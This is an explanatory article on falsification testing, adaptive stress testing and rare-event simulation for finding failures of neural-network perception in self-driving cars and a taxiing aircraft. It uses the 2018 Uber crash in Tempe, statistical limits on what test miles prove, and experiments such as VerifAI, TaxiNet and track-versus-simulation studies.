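# Falsification testing and rare-event simulation for finding failures of learned perception

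## Why average accuracy and test miles say little about rare failures

Learned perception is software, usually a neural network trained on examples, that turns camera, laser or radar data into a description of the surroundings, such as a car ahead, a runway edge on the left or a person stepping off the kerb. Driverless cars and some aircraft and weapons depend on it. Such a network learns to tell a pedestrian from a lamp post through training, which sets its parameters, often many millions of them, rather than from rules written by a programmer. Engineers can learn almost nothing about how the network will label a new image by reading those parameters, so developers judge these systems by running them. They measure accuracy on a test set (labelled examples kept out of training), or they put the system in a vehicle and count the miles between mishaps.

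Average accuracy and test miles mostly measure performance in ordinary conditions, but fatal failures tend to happen in unusual ones. A failure-seeking test chooses conditions to provoke failures instead of sampling typical conditions. The system under test may be the perception network alone or the whole vehicle or weapon software that contains it. The tester usually treats the system as a black box, running it without looking inside. The main families of methods are falsification, adaptive stress testing and rare-event simulation. How strongly their results support a claim of safety depends on a statistical question that engineers were already debating about aircraft software in the early 1990s.

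### The crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, a Volvo XC90 controlled by Uber's experimental driving software struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was walking a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry and lit by street lamps, and the car's sensors reported no faults. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's logs. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes the last seconds before the crash in detail.

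Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was doing 44 mph. From that speed the software could have stopped the car in under four seconds without exceeding its own braking limits. What happened instead was a run of changing labels, nearly all of them from the lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
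| 5.6 | vehicle (from radar) | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | several switches between vehicle and other | switches between stationary and left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane, on a collision course |

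The labels mattered because the software predicted an object's movement from its past positions and a typical goal for its label, such as a vehicle continuing along its lane. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the past positions. An object labelled "other" had no goal either, so it was considered stationary. The software therefore treated a woman walking steadily towards the car's lane as a series of new objects, each either stationary or travelling along the next lane. It never labelled her a pedestrian, and its designers had made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

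The system predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had built in a one-second delay before any emergency braking because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. After the delay, the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision, so the system was designed to sound an alert and slow the car gradually. The operator, who had been looking down towards the console where her phone lay, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, with the car still travelling at 39 mph.

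NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment among the contributing factors, so it would be wrong to attribute the crash to a single misread image. The system did detect an object in the road, and it would have passed a test that checked only for that. It failed because the object's label kept changing, and the designers of the tracking and braking rules had not planned for unstable labels. This is fairly typical of failures of learned perception in working vehicles. By the time of the crash, Uber's fleet had driven the same route about 50,000 times.

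### Four objections

Why did 50,000 laps not give more warning? Four statistical objections apply to this record and to most test records like it.

Dangerous failures are so rare that an affordable test will usually contain none, whether the system is excellent or only fair. Average accuracy also hides the failures that a test does contain. If people pushing bicycles across dark roads make up one in 100,000 images in a test set, a network that misses all of them loses only a thousandth of a percentage point of accuracy. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) reports that in driving perception, ordinary examples often outnumber safety-critical ones by more than a million to one, while the usual remedies for imbalanced data can handle about a thousand to one. The paper also points out that as a system gets safer, it produces fewer failures to learn from and count.

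There is also the objection from *unknown conditions of use*: a test result holds only for the mix of conditions in the test, and the tester seldom knows what mix the system will meet. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that any program's reliability is specific to an environment, and they knew of no way to carry an estimate from one environment to another. Uber had defined an operating domain, meaning the places, weather, speeds and traffic in which it intended the system to drive. The domain covered mapped city and country roads at up to 45 mph, by day or night, outside heavy rain and snow. It included jaywalkers, but nobody knew how many of them cross North Mill Avenue at ten at night with a bicycle.

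Tests also leave gaps between the tested points, and software can fail in those gaps because a small change in input can cause a large change in output. In the Tempe logs, the label flipped several times between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before impact, though the woman, the bicycle and the street lighting were the same and only the distances had changed. By contrast, an engineer who has loaded a beam with ten tons and with twenty can be confident about fifteen. Littlewood and Strigini observed that mechanical parts fail from too much of some recognisable stress, whereas software failures come from particular, unobvious combinations of events.

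The last objection is *change after each software update*, because test results are evidence only about the version tested. A repair can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini noted that there is no upper limit on the harm a bad repair can do. The only remedy they saw was to run the repaired program for a long time without failure. The problem is, if anything, worse with neural networks, because retraining can change all the parameters at once, leaving no small edit for an engineer to check. After the crash, Uber made its software keep an object's track when the label changes, allowed for people crossing mid-block and removed the braking delay. In a simulated replay, software from September 2018 labelled the woman correctly at about 88 metres and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. But the replay covered only that crash, and the 50,000 laps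 were completed with older software.

### What a clean record proves

The rarity objection has an exact form. Suppose that a system goes through n independent trials and that each has the same probability p of failure. The probability of getting through all of them without a failure is

(1 − p)^n

If p were large, a clean record would be a surprising piece of luck. To get a 95% upper bound on p, find the value at which a clean record would turn up only 5% of the time:

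(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.00. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, and so

p ≈ 3/n

A thousand trials without a failure establish only an upper bound of about 0.3% on the failure probability. The true value could be zero or just under that bound, and we can't tell which from the trials alone.

Before the crash, the Tempe route had been driven for 50,000 laps of 11.2 miles each without a death. If we treat each lap as a trial and assume, generously, that the software never changed and that no operator ever intervened to prevent a death, this record puts the chance of a death below 3/50,000 per lap, or one in about 17,000 laps. The record was therefore compatible with one death every 190,000 miles or so, nearly 500 times the rate for American traffic as a whole.

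*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND study by Kalra and Paddock, estimates how many test miles would be enough to show that self-driving cars have a fatality rate no higher than the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If each mile counts as a trial, the rule of three gives 3 divided by 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. If one death occurred, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles.

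Even that only sets an upper limit on the rate. Measuring the rate takes far more driving, because the relative error of a count of x rare events is about 1/√x. To estimate the death rate within 20% at 95% confidence, Kalra and Paddock needed (1.96/0.2)², or 96 deaths. At the human rate, that takes 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same 100 cars. Showing with reasonable statistical power that a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers takes 11 billion miles, and showing a 5% improvement takes 215 billion. Injuries and crashes are more common, so fewer miles are enough. A fleet could show that it matches the human rate with 3.9 million miles free of reported injuries, or 1.6 million free of reported crashes. Showing a 20% improvement takes 161 million miles for injuries and 65 million for crashes, or about seven years and three years with the same 100 cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded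 that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths or injuries before a car goes on sale. They thought it might be possible to assess crash rates this way, but that even this might take years.

People still argue about these figures. In December 2025, Strigini himself defended the inference, on the condition that neither the system nor the way people use it changes in the meantime. Jones (2025) quoted his mailing-list post in the thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, where a participant asked why anyone should stop at 100 cars. A fleet of 100,000, each driving an hour a day on 250 days a year, covers 8.8 billion miles in 14 years.

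The calculation is correct, and fleets do grow. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has driven more miles than any test programme in 2016 could have planned for. But a fleet of 100,000 cars would already be in public use, so the public would bear the risk before the evidence arrived. The miles would also add up to a single estimate only if the software stayed the same for those 14 years, and no company's does. Each update makes the earlier miles weaker evidence about the current software, just as the fleet is starting to accumulate enough of them to measure rare failures.

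### The same argument about aircraft software

The requirement that engineers quote most often for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini noted that even at that rate, 1,000 aircraft operating over 30 years would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli examined what it would take to show by testing that a program has only a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a program runs for about ten billion hours on average before failing. A tester running one copy should expect to wait more than a million years for the first failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel. A single failure is also a very poor basis for an estimate, so an adequate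 test would take longer.

Most of Butler and Finelli's paper rules out ways around this problem. The obvious one is to find a fault, repair it, test again and extrapolate from the improvement. They took data from an earlier experiment in which a program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on fewer than one in a thousand after its sixth. The improvement is roughly a straight line on a logarithmic scale. For a program handling ten inputs a second, the target is a failure probability of about 3 in 10^15 per input, which the extended line reaches after 23 repairs. Waiting for the 23rd fault alone to appear would take about 340,000 years, and this estimate assumes that the trend continues through failure rates nobody has observed.

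Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in the test record of a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the expected time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. Testing finds the faults that cause frequent failures first, leaving those that rarely cause one. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in 5,000 years of running.

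Redundancy can't replace long tests unless the redundant versions of a program fail independently. Suppose three teams write the program separately and the three versions vote. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But Butler and Finelli could cite an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs. Versions failed together far more often than independence allows. Littlewood and Strigini gave a reason that holds even when the teams never speak to each other. Some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, that input is more likely to be a hard one, and the other versions are more likely to fail on it too.

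Perception errors in nearby video frames tend to be correlated, so multiplying per-frame error rates can greatly understate the chance of a run of errors. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in one frame out of a hundred. If misses were independent, the probability of ten in a row would be one in 10^20, and a car that checked ten frames before deciding would almost never miss the pedestrian. But frames a tenth of a second apart show the same person in the same coat and lighting, so whatever caused the first miss is probably still there in the tenth frame. Liu and Feng single out such runs as the dangerous errors, since a single misread frame may matter little, and add that runs are rarer than single errors and so even harder to find in data. The 3/n rule also assumes independent trials, and a million test frames from a thousand drives may be worth closer to a thousand independent trials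 than a million.

Littlewood and Strigini also worked out the matter in Bayesian terms, asking what someone who starts with no opinion about a program should believe after t₀ hours without a failure. Under one standard way of representing that ignorance, the probability of surviving a further t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a thousand hours without a failure give even odds of another thousand without one. Even odds for a billion hours require either a billion failure-free hours of testing or strong prior beliefs, in which case the conclusion comes mainly from those beliefs. In one of their examples, an assessor who wants even odds for a million hours but will test for only a thousand must more or less believe the conclusion before the test starts.

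The limit on how much reliability can be demonstrated depends on the system and on the evidence that can be collected about it. Ashmore (2014), of the British defence ministry's research laboratory, argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that software reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, but granted that this is unlikely to be practical in every case. Looking back after twenty years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) stood by their basic message in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, but complained that other writers kept attributing to them a fixed numerical limit they had never set.

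Cars are an easier case than airliners. Assuming an average speed of 25 mph, the American fatality rate is about 3 deaths in ten million hours of driving, just short of what Butler and Finelli call "ultrareliability". Computing has also become cheap, and Littlewood and Strigini accepted in 2011 that simulation had made very long tests feasible. They wrote that the doubt then shifts to whether the simulated test rig and the program that decides which runs count as failures can be trusted.

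### Three questions to put to a system

In simulation, the tester controls the conditions and can choose which ones to test. The choice depends on the question, and some notation helps distinguish the possible questions. Let x stand for everything that can vary in a run, including the weather, the other road users' movements and the noise in the sensors. The base distribution p₀(x) gives the assumed probability of each x in real use. The robustness value r(x) is the margin by which the run satisfied a stated safety requirement, and it is negative if the run broke the requirement. For example, if the requirement is to stay at least one metre from any pedestrian, r(x) could be the closest approach in metres minus one.

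Falsification tests whether a system can fail by searching for an x with r(x) below zero. It needs no base distribution. Finding one such x is enough to show that failure is possible, at least for the simulated system.

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most probable failure, the failing x with the highest p₀(x). Usually x is a sequence of small disturbances over time, and the search usually uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its choices by trial and reward. The tester needs a base distribution detailed enough to tell which of two sequences is more likely.

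Rare-event simulation estimates how often the system will fail, which is the total probability of all failing x under p₀. It is meant to need far fewer runs than ordinary sampling, and the whole estimate depends on p₀.

It is easy to confuse one question with another, and the Tempe investigation contains an example. The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo simulated how that system would have performed, using 20 variations of the pedestrian's walking speed and crossing angle. The simulated car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

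If the requirement is "no collision", Volvo's test found three counterexamples, which show that the system can fail. Identifying the most likely of the three would require probabilities for speeds and angles. Volvo built the variations around the video of one crash and did not draw them from a distribution of real crossings, so 3 in 20 is not an estimate of how often the system fails. The simulation also assumed ideal sensors, so it did not test learned perception, the part that went wrong in the Uber software.

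### Weighting the failures

The question of how often looks as if it should bring all the old trouble back. The direct method is naive Monte Carlo: draw N conditions from the base distribution, run the system on each and count the failures. If the true failure probability is p, the relative standard error of the estimate is

√((1 − p) / (N · p))

and O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, draw the consequence that the number of runs must grow in proportion to 1/p. Halve the failure rate and the bill doubles. This is Kalra and Paddock's problem again, with processor time in place of miles.

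Importance sampling gets round it. The tester draws conditions from a proposal distribution q(x), an altered set of probabilities under which failures are common, and corrects for the alteration afterwards. The correction rests on one line of algebra. The failure probability is the sum of p₀(x) over all failing x. Multiply and divide each term by q(x), and the sum becomes

p = Σ [x fails] · (p₀(x) / q(x)) · q(x)

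where the bracket is 1 if x leads to a failure and 0 if it does not. (For continuous conditions the sum is an integral.) The right-hand side is now an average over conditions drawn from q, so the tester can estimate it from N such draws x₁ to x_N:

p̂ = (1/N) · Σ [xᵢ fails] · p₀(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Each failure's weight is its probability in real use divided by its probability in the test. A failure that the test made a thousand times more likely counts as one thousandth of a failure.

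Some numbers show what this buys. Say that failure has probability 1 in 100,000 under the base distribution and 1 in 10 under the proposal, and say that the weight p₀/q is the same for every failure. It must then be 1/10,000. A thousand runs from the proposal produce about 100 failures, so the estimate comes to about (100/1,000) × (1/10,000), or 1 in 100,000, as it should. Because the weight is constant, all the uncertainty is in the count of failures, and the relative error is

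√(0.9 / (1,000 × 0.1)) ≈ 9.5%

Naive Monte Carlo would need about 11 million runs to reach the same 9.5% error, according to its error formula with p = 0.00001. A thousand runs would most likely have produced no failures, and the 3/n rule would then have given a ceiling of 0.3%, 300 times the true value.

Gains of that size occur in practice. Sarkar and Czarnecki (2019), in *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles*, reported a speed-up on the order of ten thousand over plain sampling for a scenario in which a human driver cuts in ahead of an automated car. Only the other driver's speed and the gap varied, and a simple car-following formula stood in for the automated car's software. With a camera network and a street full of people, x has many more dimensions and a good q is much harder to find. The best possible proposal is the base distribution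 restricted to the failures. Every weight then equals p and a single run gives the exact answer, but the tester would have to know p already to construct this proposal.

Real proposals are approximations, so their weights vary. If some failures are much rarer under the proposal than they should be, the few that turn up carry enormous weights, and the estimate changes sharply each time one does. Liu and Feng warn that in complicated traffic the variance can grow until importance sampling becomes severely inefficient. Sarkar and Czarnecki also state with the derivation that q must give some probability to every failing condition that has any under p₀. Otherwise, the estimate omits any kind of failure that q leaves out.

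The formula takes the base distribution p₀ as given, so the 9.5% measures only sampling error. If the failing conditions are ten times as common on the road as they are in p₀, every weight is ten times too small. The estimate is then ten times too low, but its error bar stays at 9.5%. In Tempe, the unknown was how often people walk bicycles across North Mill Avenue after dark, which more simulated runs would not have revealed.

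## Searching for failures in a taxiing aircraft and a car on a test track

Falsification needs no base distribution, so a tester can look for a crossing that ends in a collision without knowing how often people walk bicycles across a road at night. The search does need a way of describing scenes, a requirement that a program can check, and a simulator. *VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) presents a toolkit from the University of California, Berkeley, that combines these with several methods for choosing the next test. Daniel Fremont then worked on two larger experiments, both published in 2020. One tested a Boeing system that steers a taxiing aircraft using a camera, and the other repeated simulated tests with a real car on a test track.

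### How VerifAI looks for failures

VerifAI searches over features a person would use to describe a scene, such as the time of day or the colour of a parked car, and the simulator turns each choice of features into images. This space is much smaller than the space of all pixel combinations, which are too many to search exhaustively and nearly all look like static. When the search finds a failure, engineers can describe the situation in which it occurred and look for that situation on a real road or runway.

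The tester describes the possible scenes in Scenic, a programming language that accepts a range or a probability distribution where an ordinary program would need a fixed value. Each run of a Scenic program therefore produces a different scene that fits the description. Dreossi and colleagues wrote a program for a crash in Tempe in March 2017, a year before the fatal one there. A driver turning left hit an automated car going straight through an intersection, where two lanes of stopped traffic had hidden the cars from each other. The program puts the two cars in their lanes, places a third so that it blocks the view, give or take half a metre sideways, and adds a fourth 5 to 8 metres behind the third. More recently, *ScenicRules* (2026) builds a driving benchmark on Scenic, and *VAST* (2026) uses it to test the open-source driving software Autoware.

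Next, the tester states the requirement in temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. VerifAI uses metric temporal logic, a version that can also set time limits on those terms. For the Boeing aircraft, one requirement was "always stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline". A weaker one was "within 10 seconds, get to within 1.5 metres of the centreline and stay there for the rest of the run".

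VerifAI then sends a scene to the simulator, the system under test drives or steers through it, and a monitor converts the recorded path into a robustness value. Let d(t) be the aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres at time t. For the "always" requirement, the robustness value is the smallest margin in the run:

r = min over t of (1.5 − d(t))

The weaker requirement lets the aircraft choose the moment s, within the first 10 seconds, from which the band applies:

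r = max over s ≤ 10 of [ min over t ≥ s of (1.5 − d(t)) ]

Suppose an aircraft starts 6 metres off the line and steers back to it within 8 seconds, and its largest deviation after that is 1.2 metres, at second 20. Its robustness value is 0.3. If it instead swings out to 4 metres at second 20, the swing counts for every choice of s, so the value is −2.5.

The robustness value ranks the passes, so a search can look near the runs that only just passed. A plain pass or fail can't guide the search until it finds the first failure. VerifAI's active samplers use the robustness values to choose new scenes. One of them, the cross-entropy method, draws a batch of scenes, shifts its probabilities towards scenes like those with the lowest values, and draws again. Passive samplers ignore the results and include plain random sampling and the Halton sequence, a fixed list of points that covers a space more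 evenly than random points do. VerifAI records the conditions and result of each failure in a table, which the tester can search for patterns.

In one trial by Dreossi and colleagues, a simulated car had to change lanes to avoid traffic cones and a broken-down vehicle. A neural network estimated the distance to the cones, and the car began to change lanes when the estimate fell below 15 metres. The search could vary the positions of the objects, the colour of the broken-down vehicle, and the car's speed and reaction time. It showed that the network missed the cones when the vehicle behind them was orange, so the car changed lanes too late and crashed. Few engineers would have listed an orange vehicle as a hazard beforehand, although the cause is obvious from the image.

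### An aircraft and its own shadow

TaxiNet is an experimental Boeing system for keeping an aircraft on a runway's centreline as it taxis. A neural network uses each image from a forward-facing camera on the right wing to estimate how far the aircraft is to the left or right of the line and how far its nose points away from the runway's direction. A hand-written controller uses the two estimates to steer the aircraft. Researchers have also put TaxiNet through adaptive stress testing.

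Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, tested TaxiNet in the flight simulator X-Plane. Boeing did not tell the Berkeley researchers which images it had used for training, so they could not aim their tests at known gaps in the training data. Their Scenic program varied the clouds, the rain and the time of day, from 6 a.m. to 6 p.m. It also started the aircraft up to 8 metres to either side of the centreline and up to 30 degrees off course. Each run lasted 30 seconds. Because many runs began outside the 1.5-metre band, the researchers used the weaker requirement, which allows a 10-second grace period.

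Random sampling was enough to find failures. In more than 4,000 runs, TaxiNet met the requirement only 55.2% of the time, and the aircraft left the runway in 9.1% of runs. The runs produced about 1,800 counterexamples. To explain them, which was harder than finding them, the researchers plotted the robustness value against each condition in turn.

Some causes were easy to find. The aircraft did about equally well along the whole runway except between 1,350 and 1,500 metres, where it strayed up to about 30 metres beyond the permitted band (a robustness value of about −30). The airport map showed that another runway crossed this one at about 1,450 metres, and the markings disappeared at the crossing. TaxiNet also failed consistently in the dim light of early morning.

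The afternoon results were harder to explain, because TaxiNet did better under dark cloud than under a clear sky at 2 p.m. but much worse under the cloud at 8 a.m. Brightness could not be the problem, because the network did very well at noon. When the researchers compared images from different times, they noticed that the aircraft's shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. Cloud makes the shadow much fainter. To check whether the shadow was the cause, they fixed the aircraft's position, cleared the sky and varied only the time of day, first with shadows and then with X-Plane's shadow rendering switched off. Without shadows, the afternoon swings in performance disappeared.

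The researchers also tested whether the network or the controller caused the failures. They reran the failing cases with the aircraft's true position and heading, taken from the simulator, in place of the network's estimates. TaxiNet then met the requirement every time, so all the failures came from the network's estimates. In a real aircraft, the same test would need an independent and very accurate way of measuring position.

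The 45% failure rate is for an aircraft that starts at a random position up to 8 metres off the line, at a random hour of daylight. Aircraft at real airports don't start this way, so the rate doesn't predict how often the system would fail in service. The shadow and the crossing runway matter however likely they are, because both occur at real airports. But every image came from the X-Plane simulator, and Fremont and colleagues did not check whether a real shadow causes the same errors.

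### What retraining changed

Fremont and colleagues then used the simulator to produce new training images. They kept the number of images and the training settings the same as Boeing's, so any improvement had to come from the choice of images.

| Training images | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original set | 55% | 9.1% |
| Random scenes from the test program | 82% | 3.9% |
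| Scenes spread evenly by the Halton sequence | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra scenes near the crossing and the runway's start | 86% | 0.5% |

Retraining on varied scenes removed the dependence on time of day and cloud. With 4,000 runs for each version, chance could explain the difference between 82% and 83%, but the fall from 3.9% to 0.6% in runs that left the runway is far too large to be chance. Part of the overall gain came from testing the new networks on the same family of scenes they had learned from, whereas Boeing's network may have learned from quite different ones.

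Failures at the crossing were harder to fix. After training with extra images of the crossing, the aircraft rarely left the runway there but still typically strayed several metres. It also did worse along the rest of the runway than it did with the two networks trained on general scenes, because the training set was no larger and so had fewer images of everything else.

Adding images to the existing set did not reliably help either. The researchers took the network that had scored 82% and continued training it with 20% more images. The score rose to 85% when the added images were more general scenes, stayed at 82% when they came from failures that the cross-entropy method had found, and fell to 73% when they showed the crossing. Littlewood and Strigini's warning that repairs can introduce new faults applies here. An engineer who retested only the crossing could have missed the damage elsewhere.

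The cross-entropy method worked well as a search. After about 1,200 runs on the 82% network, it gave 79% of its probability to starting points between 1,400 and 1,600 metres and 16% to those between 1,200 and 1,400 metres, close to where the plots showed the worst performance. The result is a proposal distribution learned from robustness values, which Fremont and colleagues used only to generate training images. With its failures weighted by a base distribution, the same search could also be used to estimate how often TaxiNet fails.

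Fremont and colleagues wrote that even the best version's 14% failure rate was clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system, though TaxiNet was a prototype that nobody intended to deploy. Falsification helped them find specific faults and remove some, but it gave no reason to think they had found them all. They stopped after one round of testing, diagnosis and retraining.

### From simulation to the track at GoMentum

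The second experiment addressed the simulation-to-reality gap, the difference between a system's behavior in simulation and in the physical world. Fremont and another group of colleagues tested a Lincoln MKZ at GoMentum, a test track in California. The car ran Apollo 3.5, driving software from an open-source project led by the Chinese company Baidu, and detected objects with lidar. A dummy on a moving platform served as the pedestrian.

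*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes 1,294 simulated tests, drawn at random from a Scenic description without using robustness values to guide the selection. About 2% of the tests, or roughly 26, were unsafe. The researchers then picked seven tests, some that the simulated car had failed and some that it had passed, and repeated them on the track in 23 runs.

| Result in simulation | Runs on the track | Unsafe on the track |
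|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 5, including one collision |
| Safe | 15 | 1 |

Among the tests that had failed in simulation, only one of the unsafe runs on the track was a collision. In the others the car came too close to the dummy without touching it, which counts as a failure when the requirement sets a safety margin. The only unsafe run among the tests that had passed in simulation was also a near miss, in a test labelled M3, which simulation alone would have recorded as safe.

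Other runs of M3 were safe, and the runs of another test, M2, also varied. On a track, the dummy never sets off at the same instant relative to the car, and the lidar never returns the same points twice. Such differences can decide the result if the test leaves the car only a small margin. So a track test has some probability of failure rather than one true outcome for the simulator to match, and three or four repeats give only a rough idea of that probability.

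The results support the conclusion that the simulation carried information about the track. If it had carried none, the six unsafe runs would have fallen at random among the 23, and the chance of at least five landing in the group of eight would have been less than 1%. This calculation probably overstates the evidence, because it treats the runs as independent when they repeat only seven tests. There were also far too few runs to say how good the simulation was. At 95% confidence, five unsafe runs out of eight are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 24% to 91%, and one out of 15 with a rate from 0.2% to 32%.

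The second of those ranges matters more for safety, because nearly all the simulated tests were passes. If one in 15 of those passes would have been unsafe on the track, the simulation missed about 85 dangerous tests and found about 16. The true share could be far lower, since the researchers chose the seven tests deliberately and may have favoured close calls. But 15 runs are too few to rule out that most of the real failures were among the tests that the simulated car passed.

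The experiment also provides limited evidence about learned perception, because the researchers attributed only one of the six unsafe runs on the track to perception. A whole-vehicle test can show that a car is dangerous without showing anything about its detector, so diagnosing the failures matters as much as counting them. One perception failure, with one lidar-based system and one kind of obstacle, gives no basis for comparing how often simulated and real detectors fail.

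### Small cars, real and simulated

Full-size track tests are expensive, so later researchers turned to model cars, which can crash hundreds of times cheaply. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) used a 1:16 scale car on an 11-metre track and built a matching simulation. They tested three neural networks that steer directly from camera images. In ordinary conditions, all three drove 50 laps without leaving the track, both physically and in simulation. The researchers then altered the camera images while the car was moving, using 19 kinds of corruption such as blur, fog and noise, each at five strengths.

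That made 285 pairs of tests. In 58% of them, the result was equally severe in simulation and on the real track. In 27% it was worse on the real track, and in 15% it was worse in simulation. Simulation therefore understated the severity more often than it overstated it. When the researchers deliberately attacked the network by adding a pattern designed to mislead it, the result was worse in simulation in 16 of 36 pairs and worse in reality in none. Stocco and colleagues suggested that clean artificial images are easier to attack than noisy real ones.

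Stocco and colleagues trained each network twice, once on simulated images and once on real ones, so the two figures in each pair differ in the trained network as well as the setting. A company that trains a single network and runs it in both settings could see a different gap.

Stocco and colleagues' most practical finding was a way to choose which simulated tests to repeat on the real track. The real car failed 25 of 86 tests that the simulated car had passed. They also measured how uncertain each network was in simulation by switching off random parts of it and seeing how much its steering changed. Repeating only the more uncertain half of the passes on the real track would have caught 21 of the 25 failures and saved about 13 hours of testing. It would have missed the other four, in which the car left the track and could not get back.

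*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) came closer to finding where the gap arises. It tested a model car with two kinds of driving software. One was a neural network that steered from camera images. The other grouped points from a depth sensor into obstacles using a hand-written rule, with separate steps for planning and control. The tests included pure simulation, real driving and two mixtures of them. In one mixture, the real car moved around the room while its software received simulated sensor data. In the other, the software received real sensor data with simulated obstacles drawn in. The table gives the number of failed runs.

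| Software and course | Real car | Pure simulation | Real car, simulated sensor data | Real car, obstacles drawn into real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, difficult course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Depth-sensor software, difficult course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Depth-sensor software, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 0 of 3 |

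On an easier course, nothing failed in any setting. On the difficult course, the simulation produced failures of the camera network that never happened in reality and missed real failures of the depth-sensor software. In the unfamiliar room, it missed every failure of the camera network. The samples are small, but a difference between five out of five and none out of five is unlikely to be due to chance.

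To find the cause of the depth-sensor failures, Lambertenghi and colleagues did what Fremont's team had done with TaxiNet and gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles. The real car then completed all eight runs, and its path closely matched the simulated one. So perception had caused the failures, and the simulation had missed them because its sensor data were too clean. The simulated car also moved incorrectly in places (it turned left in a circle with a radius 45% too small), but putting the real car's movement into the loop helped little while the sensor data stayed artificial. Drawing obstacles into real data reproduced the real failure counts in every row of the table. This method is promising for testing learned perception, but it is slower than pure simulation because a real car has to drive every run.

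Newer work checks more carefully which simulated results can be trusted. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) tests a learned controller, with no perception involved, on manoeuvres such as the J-turn, in which a car reversing at speed spins round to face forwards. It uses simulation to choose the safest places to try the manoeuvre, then measurements from the real vehicle to check which simulated quantities carry over. The shape of the path carried over directly, but turning rates had to be adjusted for speed because the real car peaked at 5.6 metres per second and the simulated one at 12.8. The simulated body barely rolled despite sharp sideways acceleration, which suggested that the suspension model was too stiff.

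*Fail2Drive* (2026), a benchmark of unfamiliar driving situations, pairs each unfamiliar situation with an ordinary one at the same place and in the same traffic to isolate the effect of the change. It does not claim that its results carry over directly to real roads. Better images, including those from the driving worlds that companies such as Waymo now generate with neural networks, may narrow the perception gap, but they won't make the other road users behave realistically. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, point out that popular simulators still move the surrounding traffic by simple rules or replay recorded paths. Replayed drivers cannot react to anything the car under test does.

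### Identical tests with different results

Falsification also assumes that a counterexample remains one when rerun. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, checked this with two widely used driving simulators, CARLA and BeamNG, in five combinations of simulator, driving software and test type. They generated 1,000 random tests for each combination (100 for the slowest) and ran each test ten times. They called a test "flaky" if it passed in some runs and failed in others.

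The share of flaky tests depended heavily on the combination and the requirement. For Pylot, driving software that uses neural networks for perception, 6% of tests were flaky on keeping a safe distance from other vehicles. For Transfuser, a single network that drives from sensor data, 40% were flaky on staying in lane. The highest figure was 74%, for BeamNG's built-in driver on the distance requirement. In a simple setup with one lane and no other traffic, 1% of tests were flaky. Neither Pylot nor Transfuser had any flaky tests on keeping clear of static objects or reaching the destination.

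Discarding the odd runs would not solve the problem. Amini and colleagues watched videos of 40 flaky tests and found only one with physically impossible events, in which the street vanished from under the car. In some of the others the car behaved erratically, such as by turning in circles, but many showed normal driving with small differences in timing. In two runs from the same starting scene, the car stopped short of a bicycle the first time and hit it the second.

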